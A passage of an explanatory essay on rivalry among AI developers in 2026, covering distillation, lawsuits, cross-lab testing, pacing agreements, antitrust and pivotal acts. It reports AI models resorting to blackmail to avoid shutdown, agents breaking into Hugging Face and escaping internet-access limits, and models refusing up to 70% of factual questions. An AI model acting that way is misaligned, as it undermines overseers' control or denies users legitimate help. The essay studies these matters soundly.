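The evidence is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic says it caught that campaign while it was still running, found that its timing matched MiniMax's public product plans, and saw nearly half the traffic switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. For Moonshot, Anthropic says data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says other companies saw the same activity on their own systems in some cases. These claims are specific, but Anthropic didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't verify them.

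The reports about Astra are much weaker. IBTimes UK points out that nobody has published server logs or training data to support them, and that similar outputs don't prove copying. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

In July, the American government made its own claims of IP theft against Moonshot over its Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some researchers said there was no evidence for the claims and others credited Moonshot with real technical innovations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that even Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called the model "pretty good" and wouldn't confirm that Moonshot had used distillation to build it.

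The two governments also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling it a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. In July, Beijing had accused American companies of training on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists distillation as a harm alongside biological misuse and weapons development.

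The ministry has a point about double standards. Musk's testimony means that at least one American company has distilled an American rival's model. Anthropic also paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how little sympathy the company's complaint about distillation received as a result. But the American companies' conduct does not affect whether the Chinese ones used fake accounts. If they did, they broke a contract, even though distillation itself is legal.

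### What copying does to the race

Distillation, like the theft of a model's parameters, helps the copier catch up without slowing the original developer. In the 2013 race model, a smaller gap between developers makes a disaster more likely. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. It cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies come so close with far less computing power.

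Nobody knows how much of the catching up comes from copying. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation has spread from universities into industry. According to the article, distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do and doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. Copying alone could never put a model ahead of all the models it copies, so a Chinese developer that wants to lead still has to do its own research.

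Anthropic also argues that copied models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because someone who wants Claude's programming skill will collect its programming answers and has no reason to collect its refusals to help with a biological weapon. But a developer can add its own safeguards after copying, so the danger depends on whether it does. Anthropic's post includes no tests of the copied models.

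Anthropic's complaint also supports the case for American limits on chip exports to China, which the company has long backed. Anthropic argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is, which leads people to conclude wrongly that the limits have failed. It adds that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic would gain commercially if the US government accepted it.

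The limits may also encourage copying. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the American think tank CNAS, describes distillation as part of China's effort to overcome its growing shortage of computing power. A company that can't buy enough chips has more reason to copy what a rival has built with its chips. This commercial dispute has also drawn in both governments. In July the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions for covert distillation that amounts to theft. China later promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

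### Defences that move the problem

Developers have mostly responded with technical defences. Semafor reported that OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for customers who are scoring its models' answers, trying to extract the models' reasoning or generating large amounts of training data. A Russian news article, *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026), reports that by 28 July OpenAI had blocked the accounts in the campaign it linked to Moonshot and shared its findings with other developers.

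In October Anthropic said that its new safeguards had cut the amount of data that distillers collect from Claude by about 90% to 99%. This is the company's own early estimate and covers only the campaigns it detected. Unnamed sources told reporters that the Chinese developers then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If so, Anthropic's safeguards unintentionally shifted some of the distillation to a competitor, and the American companies would all do better by strengthening their defences together. They have begun to share information about these campaigns.

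The defences may harm safety. A model's written reasoning is useful both to distillers and to outside researchers who want to know why the model did something. A company that hides this reasoning from competitors also hides it from those researchers, unless it makes an exception for them.

### Taking rivals to court

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued to stop it from turning from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, and accused it of abandoning its mission to benefit humanity. He also accused it of telling investors not to fund rivals such as xAI, which Musk had founded in 2023. If OpenAI did this, it was trying to undermine competitors, possibly unlawfully, but no court has found that it did.

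In May 2026 a federal jury decided that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk has said he will appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*.

Musk's lawsuit failed to stop OpenAI's reorganisation. A judge refused in March 2025 to freeze the plans while the case went on, and OpenAI completed the reorganisation that October. Both sides spent money and attention on the case, and the 150 billion dollars Musk was asking for would have severely harmed OpenAI if he had won. But the clearest effect on the rivalry went against Musk, who admitted in cross-examination that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Three months after the verdict, OpenAI used this admission as a reason to cut off Cursor.

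Musk's motives for suing OpenAI are disputed. He was an early donor with a real grievance about what OpenAI had become, but he also owned a competitor that would have gained if he had won. Outsiders can't easily tell whether he wanted to reform OpenAI or cripple it.

xAI brought its own case in September 2025. It accused OpenAI of hiring away its employees to get at trade secrets, including its source code and the way it runs its data centres. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that it described wrongdoing by people who had left xAI but not by OpenAI itself. This is an important distinction for anyone counting cases of undermining. An employee who takes files to a new job may have stolen them without the new employer asking for them, or even knowing.

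### Hiring a rival's staff

AI companies recruit one another's researchers, who are free to change jobs. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired several OpenAI researchers for a new laboratory to pursue superintelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A senior Meta executive told staff that such offers were limited to a few top positions. OpenAI's head of research told employees that the company was revising their pay.

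The hiring certainly moved money, mostly from shareholders to researchers. There is little sign that it slowed OpenAI, which released GPT-5 that August, but that model was nearly finished, and a loss of researchers would show up in later ones. Hiring also differs from sabotage because the researcher keeps working, so one team's loss is roughly the other's gain. In the 2013 race model, this is still a concern when a trailing team hires from the leader, because the leader loses capability as the trailing team gains it, which narrows the gap between them.

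Recruitment can also take safety researchers away from a rival. In the best-known example, Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic later that month. OpenAI disbanded his team. But Leike said he left because OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety, so OpenAI's own conduct caused his departure more than Anthropic's recruiting did. His research may also have made more progress at Anthropic, which wanted it, than it would have at OpenAI.

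### Paying for opposing campaigns

People and companies tied to AI developers also fund opposing sides in American elections. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, backs candidates who favour light national rules over stricter state laws. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman, who gave as an individual. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

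Both sides are spending money to argue about rules that would apply to the whole industry, and Anthropic would have to obey the safeguards it is paying to promote. It would therefore be a stretch to call either side's spending an attack on a competitor. But such rules can still burden one company more than another. If testing becomes compulsory, a company that already tests its models carefully has to change little, while a competitor that has skipped the tests has to slow down. The rule would protect the public even if the company promoting it had selfish reasons.

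Nobody knows yet how much this money has changed, because candidates win and lose for many reasons and many groups press legislators to amend bills. But it could affect safety more than the disputes over contracts. OpenAI lost a useful tool when it lost access to Claude, whereas a campaign that blocked minimum safety requirements in law could leave every developer in the race less careful.

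## When should a developer help or hold back for a rival?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were testing each other's models for dangerous behaviour a few weeks before Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Neither company gave up much by running these tests, but other kinds of cooperation could make a developer fall behind its rivals.

| What a developer might do for a rival | What it gives up |
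| --- | --- |
| Share its safety findings | Some of its lead, if the findings also help to make models more capable |
| Let the rival test its models | Control over who sees their faults |
| Keep to a common pace | Time, which a rival that cheats can use to get ahead |
| Stop competing and assist | Its own chance of finishing first |
| Share the gains | Part of the profits if it wins |

Even sharing safety findings can be awkward, because evidence of a danger can also show others how to create it. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up its research, then removed much of the evidence from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that publishing the causes of the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for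 others to go faster".

Developers can share the gains from AI without slowing down or revealing anything. Sharing lowers enmity, because a developer that would get a share even if it lost has less reason to take risks to win. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic recently gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. But the gift wasn't meant for OpenAI or Google, so it gives them little reason to accept second place.

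### When holding back pays

Askell and colleagues work out when a company should expect to gain by cooperating, which they define as keeping up its investment in safety. The answer depends on four possible outcomes and on how likely the company thinks its rival is to cooperate. The numbers here are illustrative and show the company's own results.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
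| **Company holds back** | 10 | 4 |
| **Company races** | 9 | 5 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p + 4(1 − p) and racing is worth 9p + 5(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 50%, so the company should hold back if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same.

Five conditions make cooperation more attractive:

- **Trust:** the company is more confident that its rival will hold back.
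- **Shared gains:** mutual restraint is worth more.
- **Low exposure:** holding back alone costs less.
- **Low advantage:** racing alone brings less.
- **Shared losses:** a race between both is worse for both.

Raising the 10 to 11, or lowering the 9 to 8, cuts the confidence the company needs from 50% to 33%. So does raising the 4 to 4.5 or lowering the 5 to 4.5. But if racing alone were worth 11 instead of 9, no amount of trust would be enough, and the company would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

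Cooperation is easier because real companies make this choice repeatedly. One can hold back a little, see whether its rival does the same, and start racing again if it doesn't. Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress could remove this option, because a single round might then decide the contest.

### A six-week delay

Anthropic faced such a choice in the autumn of 2026. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, described the company's plans on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

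Trust between the companies was low, and no rival had publicly promised to match the delay. But in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Six weeks is less than an eighth of a year, so the delay could achieve only a small part of that reduction unless others joined in.

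Anthropic was also fairly vulnerable to competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Close competition also increases the advantage of racing while a rival waits. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

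The best argument for restraint is that a developer and its rivals could suffer the same losses. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. That would hurt Anthropic no matter who built the swarm. But Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that he didn't explain how he reached this forecast, and a rival that doubts the forecast has less reason to slow down.

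On these conditions, a short delay is reasonable, but a long one is hard to justify without an agreement. Anthropic also wanted the time to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Both would benefit the company even if nobody else slowed down.

### Testing a competitor's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some outer safeguards for the other so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

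OpenAI tested whether the Claude models would follow their operator's instructions when a user contradicted them, resist prompts meant to get around their rules, and avoid making things up. The models handled conflicting instructions well but were easier to trick into breaking their rules than OpenAI's reasoning models. When asked factual questions without access to web search, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more wrong answers.

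Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated situations where they could help with a crime, flatter a deluded user or blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. It found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with requests such as planning a terrorist attack. Models from both companies sometimes resorted to blackmail when they had a strong incentive and a clear opportunity.

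These results are more credible than most comparisons between competitors, because each company published findings that made its own models look bad. A rival's testers also bring different assumptions and may notice faults that the developer has stopped looking for. But the models were already on sale, so neither company revealed much about its plans. Testing an unreleased model would catch problems earlier, but it would also show a competitor what the developer was about to release.

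### Promising to stop and assist

OpenAI made a far more demanding promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level general AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

Such a promise would be very valuable in the 2013 race model. In the earlier example of three teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, destroying the second team raised the chance of survival from 20% to 30%. If the second team stops voluntarily instead, the chance also rises to 30%, and nobody has a reason to retaliate. If its help also adds 0.2 to the leader's capability, the chance rises to 50%.

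OpenAI can easily avoid keeping its promise to assist a rival, because it decides whether the rival is safety-conscious, whether they share the same values, and how close the rival is to success. Two companies that are almost level could each promise to assist the leader and then disagree for years about which of them is ahead.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by it. The question is no longer far-fetched, since Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the AI race. OpenAI was still competing with it as hard as ever. OpenAI may think that Anthropic doesn't meet the conditions, or that nobody is close enough yet, but a promise OpenAI never has to explain does little to reassure a leading developer deciding how many precautions it can take.

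Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that the winning project should promise that nobody will predictably regret supporting it or not opposing it. A rival that believed this promise would have less reason to attack, because it could expect to be all right if it lost.

A commenter objected that a project could follow this rule and still punish everyone who hadn't helped it. If two projects each threatened to do this, a bystander who couldn't tell which would win would be in danger whichever one he helped. Kosoy agreed that the project should also rule out threats, by which she meant pressure that people would be better off committing in advance to ignore.

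Her promise is most useful to rivals who mainly fear being killed or robbed by the winner. It can't satisfy someone like den Otter, who considered any Power other than himself an unacceptable threat. It also shares a weakness with Yudkowsky's proposed treaty. A project that controls everyone else can break its word, so people have to judge beforehand whether it will.

### Pausing only when ahead

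Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. It replaced this policy in February 2026. Under the new one, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included the change in a list of its failings that thezvi reprinted.

The new policy is easy to defend from a single company's point of view, because the world may be no safer if Anthropic stops and a less careful developer takes its place. It also rewards restraint by rivals to some extent, since a rival that slows down increases Anthropic's lead and makes Anthropic more likely to pause.

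But if two companies with this policy are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, even if both believe their next models are dangerous. In the 2013 race model, companies also cut the most precautions when the race is close, so the promise to pause stops applying when it is most needed. Under a better policy, a company would promise to pause if its rival does and explain how the rival can check that it has.

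Calvin's list also includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei is less absolute in his November essay, where he argues that careful companies can start a "race to the top", in which others copy good practices to attract staff and customers. He thinks this still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

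### What rivals did while OpenAI paused

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026 because of its own accidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its training and slowed its wider development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. It announced in August that it had stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks. It restarted its largest planned training run at the end of that month and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

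On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and any work that let its most capable models use tools. Eight days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits set for it.

OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google released four Gemini 4 models in October and November. Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training over the summer, but it did so after break-ins by its own models.

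These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for weeks and still be among the leaders. They give little evidence about whether one company's restraint leads others to hold back, because OpenAI never asked its rivals to stop too. A company that wants others to follow has to say what it is doing, for how long, and what it would accept in return.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

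Amodei's essay of 12 September did ask others to follow. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. Now, he wrote, researchers could make good use of extra time. He wanted companies to train and release models at a pace that left time to make them safe, and proposed three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees.
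2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

The only part of the plan Anthropic committed itself to was letting evaluators watch it. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) remarked that letting others watch you isn't the same as slowing down, and that any real slowdown in the plan depended on other people. That criticism was fair in September, but Anthropic's later delay partly answers it.

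Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

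President Trump rejected a slowdown. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei had given it grounds for suspicion by asking China to cooperate on safety while wanting to keep American limits on chip exports. The two aims are compatible, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would get in return for cooperating.

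Trump did back some of the plan's first step. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. None of these limits how fast a company can go, and the accord is voluntary. By early December the three steps had got this far:

| Step | Progress by early December 2026 |
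| --- | --- |
| Evaluators inside each company | METR has six people at Anthropic; OpenAI has promised similar access; the accord's signers have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month |
| A common pace in democratic countries | No announced agreement; Anthropic has adopted some limits alone |
| Agreements with authoritarian states | The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents |

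Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. When it trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using the model in research on future models, although safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, along with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further.

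The waiting period is meant to stop AI systems from building better successors faster than people can study them. If each generation needs the help of the one before, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows between four and six. No company today produces close to 26 generations a year, so Anthropic's rule has little effect on the company now and would matter only if progress suddenly became much faster.

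ETV Bharat reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A six-week delay would offset that speedup only briefly. At the new pace, work that used to take Anthropic a year would take six months, or about seven and a half with the delay.

### Can anyone check?

An agreement to slow down is of little use if each side suspects the other of cheating. The companies can't open their records to each other, because those records would help a competitor go faster. Embedded evaluators can get around this problem by reading the records and publishing their conclusions without revealing the companies' secrets.

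Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its own risk assessments. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic can't block METR's assessments but can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

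METR carried out its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR says it was able to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A rival who reads the report therefore has to trust those conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

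It's unclear whether OpenAI would do that. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that one of METR's funders was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also says that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, a billion dollars over five years. But METR has also investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI evidently trusts it to some degree. Even so, an agreement between rivals would be stronger if each had a say in choosing the other's inspectors.

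A more practical worry is that there may be too few inspectors. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. Amodei often compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of supervisors. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the developers haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because protecting trade secrets makes that access expensive and annoying to provide.

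Some promises are easier to check than others. Six people could probably tell whether Anthropic had started pretraining a new model, because pretraining occupies an enormous number of chips for weeks. The 14-day wait would be much harder to check. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so an inspector would have to establish which version of Claude wrote the code and whether the work counted as safety research. Companies that distrust each other should start with promises about large training runs.

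### Helping a reckless rival

Cooperation can also make a safe outcome less likely, even when both sides keep their word. Suppose a careful developer is 60% likely to build a safe AI if it finishes first, and a reckless rival is 20% likely to. The rival has a 30% chance of finishing first, so the overall chance of a safe outcome is 48%. The careful developer then shares a safety method that raises the rival's chance of building a safe AI to 30%. If the method also makes the rival's models work better and raises its chance of finishing first to 50%, the overall chance of a safe outcome falls to 45%. Sharing the method improves the overall chance only if the rival's chance of finishing first stays below 40%.

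A developer should choose carefully what to share with a rival. A description of how a model escaped from a test helps the rival prevent the same accident and does little to make its models more capable. A technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably improves safety but also improves the product, so the developer should be more willing to share it with a rival that is careful or far behind.

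Cooperation may also make dangerous work look respectable. thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and argues that its "race to the top" encourages others to race to superintelligence too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. If they are right about the danger, a voluntary accord could do harm by persuading Congress that the companies have the problem under control.

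Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, that AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He doesn't say in the essay what would change his mind. His answer would be much stronger if he named a test result that would make Anthropic stop, and the evaluators would then have something definite to look for.

### A cartel with good intentions?

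Il Foglio describes Amodei's plan as a way of raising rivals' costs. A company accepts a burden voluntarily, then asks the state to impose it on competitors, who may find it harder to bear. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that such rules let established companies with large legal teams shut others out. He also asks who would oversee the regulators.

The complaint is partly justified for audit and paperwork requirements, which cost small companies proportionally more. It is weaker for limits that apply only to the most capable models, because a company that can afford to train such a model can also pay for audits.

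Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit the cartel theory very well either. A cartel's members profit by holding back together, but Anthropic delayed its training while Google kept releasing models. The delay may not have hurt Anthropic much, though. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

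An agreement between competitors can be illegal even if their intentions are good. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn price fixing and pacts to limit output without weighing their benefits. They judge many other agreements under the "rule of reason", considering whether the agreement does competition more harm than good. Holland & Knight warn that opponents could describe a pact to slow AI development as a restriction on output or innovation.

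Safety is a poor defence for such a pact. An engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that the Sherman Act doesn't allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable. A pact to slow down because competition makes AI dangerous would rest on a very similar argument.

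Companies can still work together to publish safety research, test each other's models and warn each other about attacks, as long as they don't use these contacts to settle prices or release dates. They can also lobby jointly for a law, and each can slow down on its own, even if it hopes the others will follow. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act further protects joint research and standard-setting. Courts must judge such projects by the rule of reason, and companies that register them with the government risk paying only actual damages if they lose, instead of triple damages. The Act helps a joint safety laboratory far more than a promise to do less research.

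In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI down, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The companies' obvious reply is that they have kept competing. The steady release of new models since September is disappointing for anyone who hoped for restraint, but it is evidence that there was no pact.

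Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law already distinguishes genuine safety cooperation from collusion or whether companies need clearer guidance. Existing law is probably enough for sharing research and test results, but probably not for an agreed limit on speed.

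A law that set the pace of development would avoid most of this trouble, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other. It would also bind companies that don't want to cooperate, and elected politicians, rather than the companies, would choose the limit. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, such a law has a better chance in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority from January 2027, but Trump could veto it.

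## Is it ever right to disable a rival project by force?

Agreements and laws don't stop a developer who is willing to ignore them. Suppose such a developer is about to finish an AI that will kill everyone, and nobody can persuade the developer to stop. Most people think you may use force against someone who is about to kill you. By the same reasoning, it would be permissible to disable the project by force, since it threatens eight billion people.

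Self-defence can justify force even against a developer that means no harm. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined that you are trapped at the bottom of a well and somebody throws a man down it. The man is innocent, but he will crush you unless you destroy him with a ray gun. Many philosophers think you may do so. A careless developer has less of an excuse than the falling man, because it chose to build the AI. Self-defence therefore covers more cases than Yudkowsky's Nonsuppression, which allowed force only against projects that deliberately attack.

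Four things would have to be true before an attack on an AI project counted as self-defence:

1. The danger is close and almost certain.
2. The attack would remove the danger, rather than delay it or leave it to another developer.
3. Nothing milder would work.
4. The reaction to the attack would do less harm than the danger.

The case of the man falling down the well meets all four conditions. You can see him falling, the ray gun will stop him, you can't step aside, and shooting him won't start a war. The danger from an AI project is a forecast, and informed people's estimates of the chance that superintelligence kills everyone range from almost zero to almost certain. Several other developers are close behind the leader, so stopping one project may not remove the danger. An attack would also endanger people who threaten nobody, such as the cleaners in a data centre or the patients of a hospital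 that relies on it.

The second and fourth conditions matter more than they seem to. Suppose a rival's AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone. An attack has a 50% chance of stopping it and, whether or not it succeeds, a 20% chance of starting a war that nobody survives. If the attack stops the rival without starting a war, the world has a 30% chance of surviving the remaining projects. The attack then raises the overall chance of survival from 10% to 16%. But if the remaining projects are as dangerous as the rival, the attack lowers it to 8%. The attack can also do harm if the rival is less dangerous than the attacker believes. If the chance of survival is 50% with the rival left alone and 60% with it stopped, the same attack lowers the overall chance to 44%.

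The third condition, that no alternatives remain, rules out private attacks for now because other options are still available. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its own training after accidents, a state sued the company, and Congress was considering new laws.

### The pivotal act

An attack on one project leaves the others running. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that as computers and methods improve, weaker and weaker groups will become able to build an AI that kills everyone. A careful project that builds a safe AI but does nothing about the others only gains time. He therefore thought it would have to perform a pivotal act, a single action, usually with the help of powerful AI, that prevents all other projects from causing a catastrophe. His usual example was destroying all the world's AI chips, which he offered to show how much power such an act would take, not as a plan.

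Yudkowsky also thought that no weak AI could stop every other project. An AI strong enough to do so is strong enough to kill everyone if its makers get its goals wrong. The plan therefore requires the careful project to solve the safety problem first, and to be sure that it has.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that even planning to shut down rival AI projects by force does damage. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that a developer with a safe AI should shut down all the others this way. He was relieved that the leading companies didn't seem to agree.

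A company with this plan would have to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world, and those people would find it hard to work with other institutions. As the company grew, some employees would come to doubt the plan, and their colleagues would distrust them. People who left would tell competitors about the plan, and the competitors would then fear for their property and safety and race harder. If the company did win, its staff would feel pressure to use their power before anyone could stop them. Yudkowsky made a similar argument against den Otter in 1999, saying that nobody would help a project that openly meant to crush everyone else.

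Critch also thought the reasoning behind the plan was faulty. He agreed that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He also agreed that if the first safe project left the others running, one of them would probably cause a disaster, though he would have written that "the world" left them running. But he didn't think this meant the first project had to stop them itself. Long before it could, it would have surprising new capabilities to demonstrate to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate everyone. He wanted humanity to have some way of disabling AI hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want AI developers to prepare it.

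One defender replied in the comments that nobody was committing a fallacy, because people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, where most institutions aren't worried about extinction. The commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that telling these people it's the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to care. Another commenter suggested that supporters would mostly admit that a pivotal act is unlikely to succeed, but think regulation is even less likely to.

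This reply answers the objection that the reasoning is bad, but not the objection that the plan does damage. The first defender agreed with Critch about the dangers of advocating it. Someone who thinks regulation has a 5% chance of working and a pivotal act 10% still has to consider how much the plan would reduce the 5%. If competitors learn of the plan and stop cooperating, regulation may lose most of its chance of working.

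Events since 2022 give each side some support. Alarming demonstrations did move outsiders to act. In the same year as the break-ins, six companies signed an accord with the president, and the United States and China agreed on a hotline. But neither government has limited how fast the companies can go, roughly as the pessimists expected.

A third position in the comments was that a safe AI might not need to stop anybody. It could help to develop vaccines, deter attackers or arrange agreements, and its early lead might let it grow faster than the rest. The commenter later withdrew part of this. One difficulty raised in the discussion was that a careful project spends time on safety, so less careful ones may overtake it before its protection is ready.

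### One mistaken attacker is enough

Even people who would use force only in self-defence can misjudge when self-defence applies, and the more people there are making that judgement, the more likely it is that one of them gets it wrong. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If any one of several well-meaning groups can take an action alone, the group that most overestimates its benefits decides for everybody.

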